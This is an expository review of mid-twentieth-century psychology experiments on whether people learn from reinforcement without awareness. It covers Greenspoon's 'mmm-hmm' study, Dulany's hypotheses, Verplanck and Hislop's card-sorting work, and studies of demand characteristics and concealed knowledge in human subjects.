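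Those five or six people are better evidence for learning without awareness than Greenspoon's average, because one or two aware subjects among them could not have produced the change. It is still uncertain whether they had no idea what the experimenter liked or just didn't mention it, since the invitation to tell all they could about the experiment included no question about what they were trying to say, or why.

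Sidowski's results have a similar strength and weakness. All thirteen of his subjects said more plurals, but only three could state the principle. However, he had told them to make the light blink, which gave them good reason to try out ideas. Someone who saw a blink after "roses" and went on to "tulips" and "daisies" would have said more plurals just by following the idea that flowers made it blink.

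Cohen and colleagues questioned their patients and reported finding no awareness that "good" depended on "I" and "we". The rule was much easier to find in this task, since every sentence began with one of only six pronouns. Dixon says that experiments with a similar sentence task in the early 1960s found that learning was closely associated with awareness. By then, several researchers had used longer interviews and found awareness that shorter ones missed.

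Verplanck's other experiments suggest that noticing the reinforcement may matter more for learning than knowing what earns it. He wrote that when experimenters used a smile or an "mmmm" in the hope of showing learning without awareness, many subjects did not learn. Subjects who had to record a pencil tap as a point learned more reliably. Some of them settled into a steady rate of responding after a single reinforcement, though they could not necessarily say what was earning the points. This is compatible with a limited form of Thorndike's view, in which people need to attend to the reward but not to understand the rule.

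Awareness could also stop the learning. In one of Verplanck's examples, the experimenter reinforced any mention of the subject's immediate family. The subject suddenly objected, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business," fell silent, and then changed the topic. It later emerged that the person had been worried about an alcoholic brother.

Most of Greenspoon's subjects did not state the plural rule when he briefly questioned them at the end, but this does not establish that they had no idea what prompted the "mmm-hmm". Current evidence supports the change in speech well, while the lack of awareness is plausible for some people and unproven for most.

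In response to calls for longer interviews, Greenspoon reasonably suggested in 1963 that the questions themselves may gradually lead a subject to awareness. A subject who hears several questions about the "mmm-hmm" may go back over what she said, notice all the plurals, and state a rule that she never used. Krasner and Ullmann argued that answers to an interviewer are themselves verbal behaviour, so they also depend on their consequences. An encouraging nod from the interviewer may therefore make a subject more likely to report awareness.

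Greenspoon also pointed out that even a subject's correct report doesn't show whether her belief changed her speech or the change in her speech led to the belief. The same doubt arose over Postman and Jarrett's subjects. An interview held after the change cannot easily settle this, because the experimenter would have to find out what the subject believed while she was still learning, and whether her speech changed before or after she formed the belief.

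## Did the rules that subjects stated control what they did?

Greenspoon asked his subjects about the plural rule and classified them as unaware if they could not state it. When the psychologist Don Dulany repeated the experiment in 1961, he also recorded the wrong rules that subjects gave, and these predicted who had learned.

Dixon reports that none of his subjects could say that the reinforcement followed plural nouns. But 34 thought the experimenter was studying their associations (how one word led them to the next), and 11 of these also said that the reinforcement came when they stayed in the same category. Those 11 showed a highly significant increase in plurals. The 23 who mentioned only associations showed a moderate increase, and subjects who gave no hypothesis did not differ significantly from the control group.

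### How naming jewels produces plurals

Staying in one category is a correlated hypothesis, meaning a wrong rule that still leads subjects to give more of the reinforced responses. Suppose the experimenter says "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, and a subject happens to say "rubies". She hears the sound, guesses that the experimenter likes jewels, and says "emeralds" and "diamonds", hearing it twice more. If she had said "ruby", she would have heard nothing and might have tried another topic. People who list things tend to keep to the form they started with, so by continuing the series that earn the sound and dropping the others, she says more plurals without thinking about grammar.

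A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one word in ten is a plural when she changes topic, and eight in ten are plurals when she continues a series after a plural. She continues after every "mmm-hmm" and changes topic after every silence. The share of plurals she settles into, *p*, then satisfies *p* = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* is one third. Plurals have risen from 10 to 33 per cent of her words, although she has never thought about plurals.

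Like the subject in Wilson and Verplanck's example who named cities to please the experimenter, she is wrong about what earned the reinforcement but right about what she was trying to do. When people give reasons in everyday life, they are usually saying what they were trying to do.

Dulany's results fit this explanation well, except for the 23 subjects who mentioned only associations. A subject says more plurals only if the sound affects which series she continues, and these subjects did not say that it had. They may have used the sound without mentioning it, or it may have affected their words without their knowing.

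Greenspoon offered another explanation in 1963, that reinforcement may make one word prompt another of the same kind, and the subject may notice only afterwards that her words came in categories. A subject whose words had not changed would have no such pattern to notice. The hypothesis would then be correlated with learning even if it had no part in producing it.

### From hypothesis to intention

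In 1962 Dulany distinguished three things that a subject could report, to explain how a hypothesis might lead to a response. Her reinforcement hypothesis is her idea of what the reinforcement follows and what it means ("he says 'mmm-hmm' when I name jewels"). Her behavioural hypothesis is her idea of what she is supposed to do ("he wants me to name jewels"). Her behavioural intention is what she means to do ("I'll name more jewels"). In Dulany's theory, the intention directly controls the response, and the two hypotheses affect the response only by influencing the intention.

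This would explain how a subject can know the contingency without changing her behaviour. She may see that the experimenter likes jewels but not want to please him.

Dulany also treated awareness as a matter of degree. His scale for intentions had five levels. The highest was an intention to give the correct kind of response, followed by an intention to give a correlated kind. The third was no relevant intention, and the fourth was an intention that partly interferes, such as always choosing the item on the left. The lowest was an intention to give an incorrect kind of response that tends to exclude the correct one. The subject who named jewels would be on the second level, which describes her much better than "unaware" does.

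According to Dixon, Dulany found that performance correlated 0.71 with the intention subjects reported, 0.57 with their behavioural hypothesis and 0.36 with their reinforcement hypothesis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both drops were significant. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the report could account for, about 50, 32 and 13 per cent.

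The theory predicts this order, but there is a stricter test. If a hypothesis affects performance only through the intention, its correlation with performance should equal its correlation with the intention multiplied by 0.71. The correlation with the intention would therefore have to be about 0.80 for the behavioural hypothesis and about 0.51 for the reinforcement hypothesis. The decreasing order of the correlations doesn't by itself establish either figure.

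Greenspoon's explanation could also account for that order. In Dixon's adaptation of Dulany's interview, the question about intention was how the subject went about choosing a word, while the other questions concerned what the experimenter had said or wanted. A subject who had merely noticed what she was saying could answer the question about intention better than the others. Her answer to it would then correlate most strongly with her performance, because it described that performance.

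### Longer interviews

Early investigators seldom found aware subjects. Maxwell (1970), in *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness*, cites Krasner's review, in which more than half the studies reported none. In an experiment by Hildum and Brown, the interviewer said "good" when people's answers expressed a particular attitude, and such answers became more common. Eight of the twenty people noticed the "good", but only one thought it meant approval. None thought the interviewer's reactions had influenced their answers.

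Charles Spielberger suspected that the interviews were too short. In 1961 Saul Levin, working under his direction, found that some subjects who reported no awareness in a brief interview did report it in a longer, more sensitive one. The subjects who learned were those the longer interview identified as aware. In 1962 Spielberger concluded that experiments using the longer interview gave no evidence of conditioning without awareness.

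Levin's result is a serious problem for the earlier studies, because their "unaware" groups may have included the very people who had learned.

Spielberger's finding is weaker evidence that awareness is necessary for learning. Suppose, as Greenspoon thought possible, that reinforcement changes people's speech first and they work out the rule by noticing the change. Those whose speech changed most would be the most likely to notice, and the interviewer would remove them from the unaware group, leaving people who had learned little or nothing. Spielberger would have found the same thing even though awareness had come from the learning.

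### Did the questions create the awareness?

Other behaviourists, who explained behaviour by its consequences and distrusted appeals to thoughts, shared Greenspoon's objection that questions can lead subjects to the rule. Experimenters can test this objection by asking leading questions or by leaving out the interview.

In *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research* (Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues, 1966), sixty women made up sentences and heard "good" after those beginning with "I" or "we". Each woman then left the experimenter's room and filled in two questionnaires. The first asked the purpose of the experiment, and the second, adapted from Levin's, asked more specific and more leading questions. Even on the second, two judges who scored the answers blind classed only 17 per cent of the women as clearly aware, 8 per cent as vaguely aware and 75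 per cent as clearly unaware.

If leading questions readily gave subjects the rule, more of them would probably have stated it, particularly with only six pronouns to consider. This counts against the idea that probing questions generally create awareness, but it does not show that unaware women learned. Use of "I" and "we" rose by an average of about two sentences in each set of twenty, and the ten or so clearly aware women could have produced the whole increase, as with Greenspoon's average.

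Awareness may have depended on what the experimenter expected. Among women tested by experimenters who expected conditioning, 7 per cent were clearly aware, compared with 25 per cent when the experimenter did not expect it. This is weak evidence, because the difference approached significance only when the analysis left out the clearly unaware women. Dixon cites a stronger result from Moss, who gave subjects instructions intended to make them more or less likely to report awareness. The instructions changed their awareness scores but not how much they learned, so reports of awareness can change without any change in the learning they are supposed to explain.

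Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969), in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, assessed awareness with what they called an objective instrument instead of an interview, to avoid the criticisms others had made of interviews. In a similar sentence task, only aware subjects improved. This makes it unlikely that the link between awareness and learning was just a product of interviewers' questions.

Leftwich and colleagues also varied the number of trials. Subjects who received more reinforcement did not perform better and were not more likely to become aware. This fits poorly with the view that each reinforcement automatically strengthens the response a little, although the strengthening might have levelled off early.

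### Forgotten and abandoned rules

Even a well-designed questionnaire may not reveal the ideas subjects used if they have since forgotten them or stopped believing them. Dulany saw the second risk in the common practice of interviewing subjects after a long period without reinforcement, when a subject may remember her hypothesis but no longer believe it. Hislop (1967), in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*, remarks that this procedure was excellently suited to disproving any hypotheses subjects had held.

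Verplanck (1962), in *Verbal Concept "Mediators" as Simple Operants*, gives some support to this concern, although he sided with the behaviourists. He found that people's answers at the end of an experiment were most closely related to what they had done in the last few trials. If so, a late interview can miss a rule a subject used for most of the session, or pick up one she adopted just before it ended.

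In 1965, Dixon and Oakes tried to prevent subjects from forming hypotheses by having them name colours during the ten seconds between trials. A second group had the interval free. The two groups learned equally well. In the group with the free interval, learning was related to knowing what the reinforcement followed, but the rest of Dulany's pattern did not appear. In the colour-naming group, learning was not significantly related to any measure of awareness. According to Maxwell, Hersen later found essentially the same.

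Dixon and Oakes questioned their subjects only after the last trial, as Hislop points out, so naming colours may have made it harder to remember a hypothesis rather than harder to form one. This possibility weakens the experiment's apparently good evidence that people can learn without a hypothesis.

Dixon's own experiment with 160 students also makes the earlier result less convincing. The students saw two verbs at a time and gave the past tense of one, and in the reinforced groups he said "good" after a particular kind of past tense. This time, naming a colour every second between trials significantly reduced learning. The colour naming could have taken away time the students needed to think about the rule, but it could also have distracted them from the "good".

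People rely less on memory when they are asked for their ideas while they are learning. In 1964 L. Douglas DeNike, a colleague of Spielberger's, had subjects write down their thoughts during the task to compare the timing of awareness and performance. Maxwell places him among the cognitive theorists, who held that awareness directly influences performance and found little support for conditioning without it. Written notes still leave gaps between reports, as Postman and Jarrett's questions did.

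Verplanck had subjects state their rule on every trial of a card-sorting task, which closed most of this gap. Several first stated a correct rule after three or four correct placements in a row. A run that short is poor evidence that they learned to sort correctly before stating the rule, because someone guessing between two piles gets three in a row right one time in eight.

When Verplanck observed subjects over longer periods, many were already making far fewer wrong placements before they stated the correct rule. Once they had stated it, the errors stopped almost at once. Verplanck thought that subjects gradually learned where to put the cards through reinforcement, until the spoken rule began to control their placements. A cognitive theorist could reply that they had first used partly correct rules and then found a better one. Verplanck gives no figures for this pattern, so it is hard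 to say how often a partly correct rule would have been enough to explain the early drop in errors.

### Stating a rule for every card

Verplanck's main experiment, run with Stuart Oskamp, tested whether a rule that people had just said aloud controlled what they did next. College students put each of 110 different children's trading cards on the right or the left. Half the cards showed one object or figure, and half showed two or more. The experimenters' rule was that single objects went on the right.

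One group placed the cards without comment. The other two had to state the rule they were following before placing each card. In one of these, the placement group, the experimenter said "right" when the student put the card in the correct pile, whatever rule the student had stated. In the other, the rule group, he said "right" when the student had stated the correct rule, wherever the student put the card. He accepted only abstract versions of the rule, so "single objects go to the right" was correct but "one dog goes to the right" was wrong.

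Once a student had given ten correct responses in a row, the experimenter also began to say "wrong" after four in every ten correct responses. Verplanck and Oskamp compared the rules and the placements on trials 51 to 100 of this stage to see whether this disrupted both equally.

The rule group stated the correct rule on 92.2 per cent of trials but placed only 76.8 per cent of the cards correctly. The placement group placed 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a fully reliable rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials (the exact rule on 30.2 per cent and another version of it on 18.2 per cent). The students who sorted in silence placed 71.2 per cent correctly, so having to state a rule made little difference to the sorting.

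Rilling repeated the placement group's procedure in 1962 and got similar results. His subjects placed 72.8 per cent of the cards correctly and stated a working version of the rule on 57.1 per cent of trials.

Verplanck concluded that what people say they will do and what they do are separate kinds of behaviour, and that reinforcement can strengthen either without the other. He wrote of the subject who states a rule and then puts the card elsewhere, "He does not carry out his intentions." The students stated each rule just before they acted, so neither forgetting nor a poor interview could explain the mismatch. If Verplanck was right, even a reason someone gives in advance may not control what they do.

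### Dulany and O'Connell's reply

Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963. They got the same results as Verplanck, but thought both of his discrepancies came from how he counted and the cards he used. Hislop describes their two objections.

The first problem was that Verplanck had compared correct placements with working rules as though a useless rule could never produce a correct placement. Suppose a student says that cards with borders go on the right, and borders have nothing to do with the number of objects. If she always follows this rule, about half her cards will still land in the correct pile by chance.

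We can apply this correction to his figures. The placement group stated a working rule on 48.4 per cent of trials. If they followed the rule each time they stated one, and were right on half of the remaining 51.6 per cent, they would be correct on 74.2 per cent of all trials.

| Subjects | Stated a working rule (%) | Correct placements expected if they followed their rules (%) | Actual correct placements (%) |
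|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Placement group | 48.4 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Rilling's subjects | 57.1 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
| Rule group | 94.2 | 97.1 | 76.8 |

After the correction, the placement group and Rilling's subjects both did slightly worse than their own rules predicted, not better as it had appeared. But the correction makes the rule group's shortfall larger, so that group's results need another explanation.

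Dulany and O'Connell found that nearly half of the cards were ambiguous, so a person could apply the correct rule and put the card in either pile. An invented example is a picture of a rider on a horse, which can be seen as one principal figure or two. A student who said "single objects to the right" and put the rider there had done what she said, but the experimenters might have counted it as a mistake. In the rule group, the experimenter responded only to the rule she stated, so nothing he said would have corrected her.

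The ambiguous cards could account for the whole shortfall. If 43 per cent of the cards were ambiguous and students agreed with the experimenters on half of those, the rule group would have placed about 77 per cent correctly while always following the rules they stated. We don't know the actual rate of agreement, but the calculation shows that Verplanck's figures do not establish that anyone failed to carry out an intention. Dulany and O'Connell reported that their subjects placed the cards consistently with the rules they stated.

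The reply was less successful against the idea that people can sort better than their rules would allow. Ambiguous cards would have led the placement group to misplace some cards too. Allowing for this lowers the score expected from that group's rules, so chance may no longer explain all of the difference between that score and the group's actual score. After Dulany and O'Connell corrected their own data for both chance and ambiguous cards, their subjects placed 73.7 per cent of the cards correctly, compared with the 62.7 per cent predicted from their stated rules.

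They called this difference of 11 points non-significant. By their test, a difference as large would arise by chance 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Hislop objected that the test was inefficient. A weak test can miss a real difference, so the result does not show that the stated rules covered everything the subjects used.

He also objected that Dulany and O'Connell had treated every rule as either perfect or useless. A rule that sorts 70 per cent of the cards correctly would have counted the same as one that sorts 50 per cent correctly. Correcting this might have helped them, since crediting partly successful rules could raise the predicted score and close the gap. They had already said that a full count would probably reveal no significant discrepancy.

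### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

Hislop used 100 children's cards with pictures of cartoon animals, and put a card in category B if it showed two or more animals of the same species. For each rule a subject stated, he counted how many of the 100 cards it would sort correctly, instead of assuming that a wrong rule would get 50 per cent right.

He also made it harder for subjects to rely on a rule. He told them he was studying how fast they could react, and timed them as they pressed one of two buttons. They stated the rule they had followed only after they had pressed a button and heard whether they were right, when the card was out of sight. Once they had learned to sort the cards, he showed each new card for only about a second.

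Subjects who placed each card before stating their rule for it did significantly better than their rules predicted, by roughly the margin that Dulany and O'Connell had dismissed. Yet almost every placement agreed with the rule the subject gave for it. When subjects had to state the rule first, the difference disappeared.

The rules a subject states can fit her choices and still leave out what produced them. In an invented example, a subject sees a card with two dogs, presses B, and explains that cards with dogs go in B. On the next card she sees two cats wearing hats, presses B again, and explains that cards with hats go in B. Each rule fits the card in front of her, but neither would sort the whole pack much better than chance. If her choices depend on the number of animals, she can keep sorting correctly while stating rules that would not have let her do so.

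Hislop's comparison is the best evidence in these studies that a stated rule can be incomplete at the moment of choice. The subjects had to remember for only a few seconds, and counting partly correct rules did not remove the gap between their rules and their choices. The comparison also shows why agreement between a person's reason and her action is weak evidence that the reason caused the action, because if she gives the reason afterwards, she can choose one that fits.

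It is still unclear whether Hislop's subjects knew what they were using to sort the cards. The woman in the example may have known that the number of animals mattered but found "dogs" easier to say. Hislop allowed that something on a card might have suggested a rule, which the subject then used for that card. He concluded that people's stated rules do not necessarily control successful sorting unless the task encourages them to use rules. Someone who has time to think and must state a rule before sorting may well act on it.

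One of Verplanck's less formal experiments suggests that the gap can be larger. The experimenter first reinforced four different rules in turn, five times each, and then reinforced only card placements that followed a rule the subject had not stated. Subjects eventually placed every card correctly, sometimes after several hundred trials, but they kept offering versions of the four old rules and often never stated the new one.

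Neither chance nor a partly correct rule can explain perfect sorting. But Verplanck reports that when the experimenter questioned subjects in these experiments, they often mentioned other rules they had been considering but had not said aloud. So some of those who sorted perfectly may have been using a correct rule while repeating an old one that had once earned a "right". He doesn't say how many people took part or how many failed to state the rule.

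### Certain of rules that did not exist

Verplanck also showed how easily people become sure of a rule. He tested 25 people in sets of five, in front of an audience. They saw a series of pictures, wrote down whether each was a plus or a minus, and heard "right" or "wrong". He told them that the pictures followed a simple rule and asked them to find it, but there was no rule, and he had fixed the sequence of "right" and "wrong" in advance.

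Everyone heard "wrong" on trials 1, 3, 4 and 7, and "right" on every other trial up to the thirtieth. All 25 people reported at least one rule they were certain or very sure of, such as that animals or pictures with borders were pluses. Of the 18 who marked their growing confidence as instructed, half thought they knew the rule after four or fewer "rights" in a row. They typically needed five more to become certain.

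Over the next twelve trials, four people in each set heard between one and nine "wrongs", and the fifth still heard only "right". Those who heard more "wrongs" tended to change their rule more. None of the five who heard only "right" changed it, while all five who heard nine "wrongs" did, three of them completely. Everyone who changed their rule became sure or pretty sure of the second one too.

These people were being reasonable. Someone who decides that animals are pluses and then hears "right" more than twenty times in a row has excellent evidence for that rule, even though the experimenter is deceiving them. Although the subjects were wrong about what earned the "right", they may have been correct about how they chose their answers. The experiment shows that neither certainty nor a long run of success guarantees that a person has found the real contingency.

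Verplanck was much more dismissive of the answers people gave after his experiments. He thought the answers usually did not match well with what the person had been doing, and very seldom mentioned the conditions that had led to it. "Rationalizing, not reasoning, seems to be the appropriate term," he wrote. This is a general judgement, and he doesn't say how many answers were wrong. He also observed that the answers reflected the last few trials, which suggests that some people were accurately reporting the little they remembered rather than rationalising. Hislop's measurements support the verdict better, because they show that the reasons people give after a choice can fit the choice without explaining their success.

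### Brewer's review of conditioning in adults

William Brewer, then an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, took the strongest position on the cognitive side. He titled his 1974 review of the research "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". Operant conditioning works through reinforcement. In classical conditioning, a signal such as a light comes to produce a response such as a blink, because something like a puff of air has repeatedly followed the signal. Brewer had sent the manuscript to every member of his department two years earlier (Brewer, 1972, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*).

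People's behaviour does change when experimenters reinforce it, but the dispute is about whether an automatic process or people's beliefs about the situation cause the change. Results from the longer interviews and the objective instrument favour Brewer's side, since people who had no relevant idea showed little or no learning. But these results don't show whether the idea came before the change in behaviour. Experimenters can test this more directly by giving people the idea and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

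*I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, a later study of blinking, combined two tasks so that a picture in one of them signalled a puff of air to the eye. Participants had to attend to the pictures, but many did not discover the connection over many trials, and these people did not learn to blink more at the picture that signalled the puff. When the experimenters told participants about the connection, both awareness of it and blinking at the right picture increased sharply.

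This supports Brewer even for a response as simple as a blink, which people don't usually think of as a choice. People may still be unable to report everything that guides them, though. Hislop's subjects thought about the cards as they learned and stated their ideas on every trial, but the rules they gave could not account for how well they sorted.

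## Did the subjects know the rule and conceal it?

Experimenters studying stated rules mostly believed what their subjects told them. But some of Greenspoon's subjects could have noticed that "mmm-hmm" followed plural nouns, said more of them, and then told him they had noticed nothing. An experimenter cannot easily tell such concealment from learning without awareness, because in both cases the behaviour changes and the person denies knowing why.

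### Why would a subject keep quiet?

People who agree to take part in an experiment will usually do a great deal to help. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and had to give up his watch. The experimenter said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. In another version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they tended to continue for several hours. They said afterwards that they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. Orne had only three or four people in each group and called the work highly informal.

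Martin Orne thought that subjects wanted the study to succeed and wanted to be "good subjects", so they tried to work out its purpose and behave in a way that would support it. Demand characteristics are the cues from which subjects can infer what the experimenter expects. They include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, a student who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change.

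The interview at the end has demand characteristics too. According to Orne, most subjects realise that they are not supposed to know more than the experimenter has told them, and that knowing too much will make their results useless. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the results either, so neither side looks very hard for knowledge that would spoil them. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". In his example, an experimenter has secretly arranged for other people in the room to give wrong answers. The experimenter asks the subject, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?", is relieved to hear "no", and doesn't ask further.

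A subject may also dislike looking easily led. Rosenthal and colleagues appealed to this dislike when they told half the experimenters in their study that people who condition well are "like putty in the hands of advertisers and salesmen". A trial with undergraduates had shown that this description made conditioning seem undesirable. But the same motive could lead a subject to claim knowledge she never had, because knowingly playing along sounds better than being influenced without noticing.

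Rosenthal and colleagues also found that women with a stronger need for social approval reported less awareness of the rule linking "good" to "I" and "we" (a correlation of −0.30). They suggested that these women thought it polite to "not see through" the experiment. This is possible, but women who knew the rule and wanted approval should also have used it to earn more "goods", and those with a stronger need for approval did not condition any better. These women may instead have been less suspicious.

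Orne saw limits to this helpfulness. If the experiment's purpose becomes so obvious that subjects are fully conscious of it, they tend to go out of their way to be honest, because they also want science to reach the right conclusion. He also thought that subjects mostly play the good subject without being conscious of it. In that case, a person could say more plurals because the experimenter seemed to like them, and sincerely deny doing so. Demand characteristics would explain why her behaviour changed, but she would be unaware of this and so would not be concealing anything.

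### Telling subjects the rule in advance

When a subject denies knowing the rule, the experimenter usually has no independent way to check. In 1967 the psychologist L. H. Levy avoided this problem by making sure that some subjects knew the rule before they started. Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970) describe his experiment and their repetition of it in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*.

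Levy had a confederate tell 16 people all about a verbal-conditioning experiment before they took part. Another 16 took part without this information. The informed subjects reached a higher level of the reinforced response, but the two groups improved at similar rates. In the interview afterwards, informed subjects reported awareness significantly more often than the others. Levy concluded that it was misleading to say such studies demonstrated conditioning, since people who knew the rule and were willing to help could produce the same results.

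Richman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 students. Outside the laboratory, each student met a confederate who made small talk. With half the students, the confederate also claimed to have just finished the session, and said that the experimenter was probably worried about getting the right results for his doctorate and seemed to want sentences beginning with "I" or "we". The confederate ended by saying, "Better not say I told you about it."

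The students then made up 100 sentences. The experimenter said nothing after the first 20, said "good" after "I" or "we" sentences in the next 50, and said nothing after the last 30. An interviewer who did not know which students had received the tip then questioned them at length. The interviewer counted students as aware if any answer linked "good" to "I", to "we" or to both.

By this generous standard, 29 of the 40 informed students (72.5 per cent) and 26 of the 40 uninformed ones (65 per cent) counted as aware. The difference was not significant. The confederate had told the other 11 informed students the rule, but they did not report it to the interviewer.

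The eleven may not all have concealed the rule. Many of the informed students had clearly listened to the tip, because even in the first 20 sentences, before anyone had said "good", they used "I" or "we" about 1.5 more times per ten sentences than the uninformed students did. But this is an average, and the eleven may have been the ones who ignored the tip. Some of them may also have believed it until the "goods" stopped, and then forgotten it or decided it was wrong. Richman and colleagues thought the final 30 sentences might explain why their informed students reported less awareness than Levy's.

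The confederate had also asked the students to keep a secret. They could have stated the rule without saying where they had heard it, but an interviewer might well have asked how they knew. Subjects who work out the rule themselves have not been asked to keep it secret and may be proud of discovering it. The students therefore probably had more reason to conceal the rule than subjects in most experiments.

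These results also weaken Charles Spielberger's argument, based on his longer interviews, that only aware subjects learn. Richman and colleagues pointed out that a cooperative subject may both say the rewarded words more often and answer the interviewer more fully, while an uncooperative one may do neither, even if she knows the rule. Awareness and learning would then be correlated in the data even if neither caused the other.

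### How much concealment would the earlier results need?

Levy's method shows that an interview can miss people who know the rule, but not that it missed enough of them to explain the earlier results. The figures from Richman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of whether it did.

If 72.5 per cent of people who know a rule report it, whether they were told it or discovered it, then about 36 of the uninformed students knew the rule, although only 26 reported it. About ten of the fourteen "unaware" students would therefore have known the rule, and any learning in that group would be very weak evidence of learning without awareness.

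The same rate weakens Greenspoon's result much less. Fewer than 15 per cent of his subjects stated the rule, which implies that no more than about 21 per cent knew it. Among the subjects he kept, about one in fourteen would have been concealing it. One person in fourteen cannot easily account for an average that more than doubled. If plurals began at an invented figure of 10 per cent of everyone's words, and people who knew the rule raised them to half of theirs, at least four in fourteen would have had to know it to produce that increase. If that proportion held throughout the experiment, fewer than two in five of the people who knew the rule admitted it.

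If Greenspoon's subjects knew the rule and concealed it, they admitted it much less often than students whom a confederate had asked to keep quiet. That is possible, because Greenspoon's interview was short. But correlated hypotheses seem a better explanation of the result, since Dulany found subjects who held them.

Concealment could more easily explain Thorndike's experiment with unfinished words, in which three of eight subjects apparently learned without awareness. If all eight had worked out the rules, and each had a 27.5 per cent chance of not saying so, three or more would have concealed their knowledge in about 38 per cent of such experiments. Three denials are therefore too few to show that anyone failed to work out the rules, although this does not make it likely that all eight succeeded.

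Subjects had a more specific reason to hide what they knew about the marked cards, since choosing by the blot could feel like cheating. Some still told Thorndike about it, but we don't know how many, so we can't say what admission rate his result would require.

### Subjects who guessed the purpose

Subjects may conceal that they know the contingency, or that they know what the experimenter hopes to find. Page (1969) tried to measure these two kinds of knowledge separately in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*. He studied the conditioning of attitudes rather than speech, but the dispute about awareness was the same.

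In the experiments Page was criticising, Staats and Staats told students that they were learning two lists of words at once. The experimenter said a pleasant word, such as "beautiful", whenever a certain word or nonsense syllable appeared on the screen, and an unpleasant word, such as "ugly", whenever another appeared. Students later rated the first item as more pleasant than the second. Staats and Staats left out students who mentioned the connection, and concluded that the other students' feelings had changed without awareness.

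Page thought that students noticed the connection, realised what the experimenter wanted when they saw the rating scales, and gave him those ratings. A woman in one of his earlier studies had told him that she did not really dislike the name Bill, which was her husband's, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad." An experimenter who believed her false rating would have wrongly concluded that conditioning had changed her feelings about the name.

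In the new study, Page gave 288 students a questionnaire designed to encourage honesty. It first asked about the purpose of the experiment, then moved gradually to specific questions about which syllable went with pleasant words, whether students had expected the experimenter to want certain ratings, and when they had realised this. Students' ratings were more closely related to whether they knew what the experimenter expected than to whether they knew the connection between the lists.

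Page also correctly predicted that students would show a larger effect after a semester of psychology than at the start, and a smaller one when extra syllables made the connection harder to spot. Neither the semester nor the extra syllables changed the number of pairings, so Page thought the results counted against automatic conditioning. The second result is less decisive than the first, because extra syllables could also interfere with an automatic process that depends on attention.

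Marking a scale falsely is much easier than changing one's choice of words for half an hour, so subjects in Greenspoon's task may not have pretended to the same extent. The students' answers about when they understood the purpose also relied on memory. Someone who understood it only while filling in the questionnaire might have believed that she had known all along.

The study nevertheless suggests that many people will reveal such knowledge if an experimenter asks well. Page thought subjects were unlikely to mention it unless someone asked them specifically and carefully. Orne recommended starting with "What do you think that the experiment is about?" and not accepting "I don't know" as an answer. He said most students turned out to have definite ideas if the interviewer encouraged them to guess. He also preferred an interviewer who did not know how the subject had behaved.

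But a subject pressed in this way may form her guess only when questioned, and Greenspoon had given the same warning about persistent questions. A subject may also work out the purpose by thinking about her own behaviour. To avoid this second problem, Orne questioned a separate group who had not done the task. The experimenter shows them the materials, explains what he would have asked them to do, and asks what he is trying to prove. If they guess correctly and describe the behaviour that real subjects produced, demand characteristics become a plausible explanation of the results. This method shows what subjects could have worked out, but it can't establish whether a particular subject did so.

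### A twitch too small to feel

Experimenters can also deal with concealment by reinforcing something that people couldn't do on purpose even if they knew the rule. Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects without Their Observation*, chose a twitch of the left thumb so small that nobody could see it. Electrodes picked up the muscle's electrical activity, and the equipment amplified it a million times and displayed it on a meter.

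The subject sat in a reclining chair and listened to music through earphones. The experimenter chose a size of twitch that occurred no more than once every minute or two. He then added a loud, unpleasant hum to the music. Each time he saw a twitch of that size on the meter, he pressed a key that turned the hum off for 15 seconds or, if it was already off, delayed its return by 15 seconds. This lasted for an hour.

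Hefferline and colleagues tested 24 adults but lost the records of 12 because of faulty equipment, stray signals or people who couldn't sit still. They divided the other 12 into four groups of three.

- The first group believed that the study concerned the effect of noise on body tension, and had nothing to do but listen.
- The second knew that some invisible response controlled the noise, and had to find it.
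- The third knew that the response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb.
- The fourth knew this too, and could watch a meter for the first half-hour.

All three people in the first group twitched more often during the conditioning. In the interview, they still thought they had no control over the noise, and seemed astounded to learn otherwise. Two people in the second group said they had soon given up looking for the response, but they also twitched more often. The third claimed to have found it. He described making a sequence of slight rowing movements with both hands, wriggling his ankles slightly and shifting his jaw a little to the left, then breathing out and waiting, but his thumb twitches were actually stopping the noise.

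The third group provides the best evidence against concealment. Two of its members deliberately twitched their thumbs so much that the small twitch had little chance to occur, and they showed no conditioning. If they failed while openly trying to use the rule, a person in the first group who secretly knew it could hardly have succeeded by using it. The third member did show conditioning, perhaps because he misunderstood the instructions and very gradually pressed an imaginary button instead of twitching.

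The four groups did not perform quite alike, although ABAI's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 blog post from an association of behaviour analysts, says that they performed similarly and that awareness therefore added nothing. Besides the two failures in the third group, the people with a meter earned many more reinforcements than anyone else, and continued to do so after the experimenter removed it. They never gained direct control of the single twitch, but they learned to respond rapidly within a range that included it.

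The experiment has other weaknesses. Six people in the first two groups is a very small sample, especially after half the records were lost. The experimenter also judged by eye which needle movements counted, knowing what he hoped to find. There was no group that heard the hum start and stop regardless of their thumb movements, which would have shown whether the noise itself made people twitch. The post reports that twitching declined once it no longer stopped the hum. Since the hum was then continuous, this is some evidence that the noise itself did not cause the twitching.

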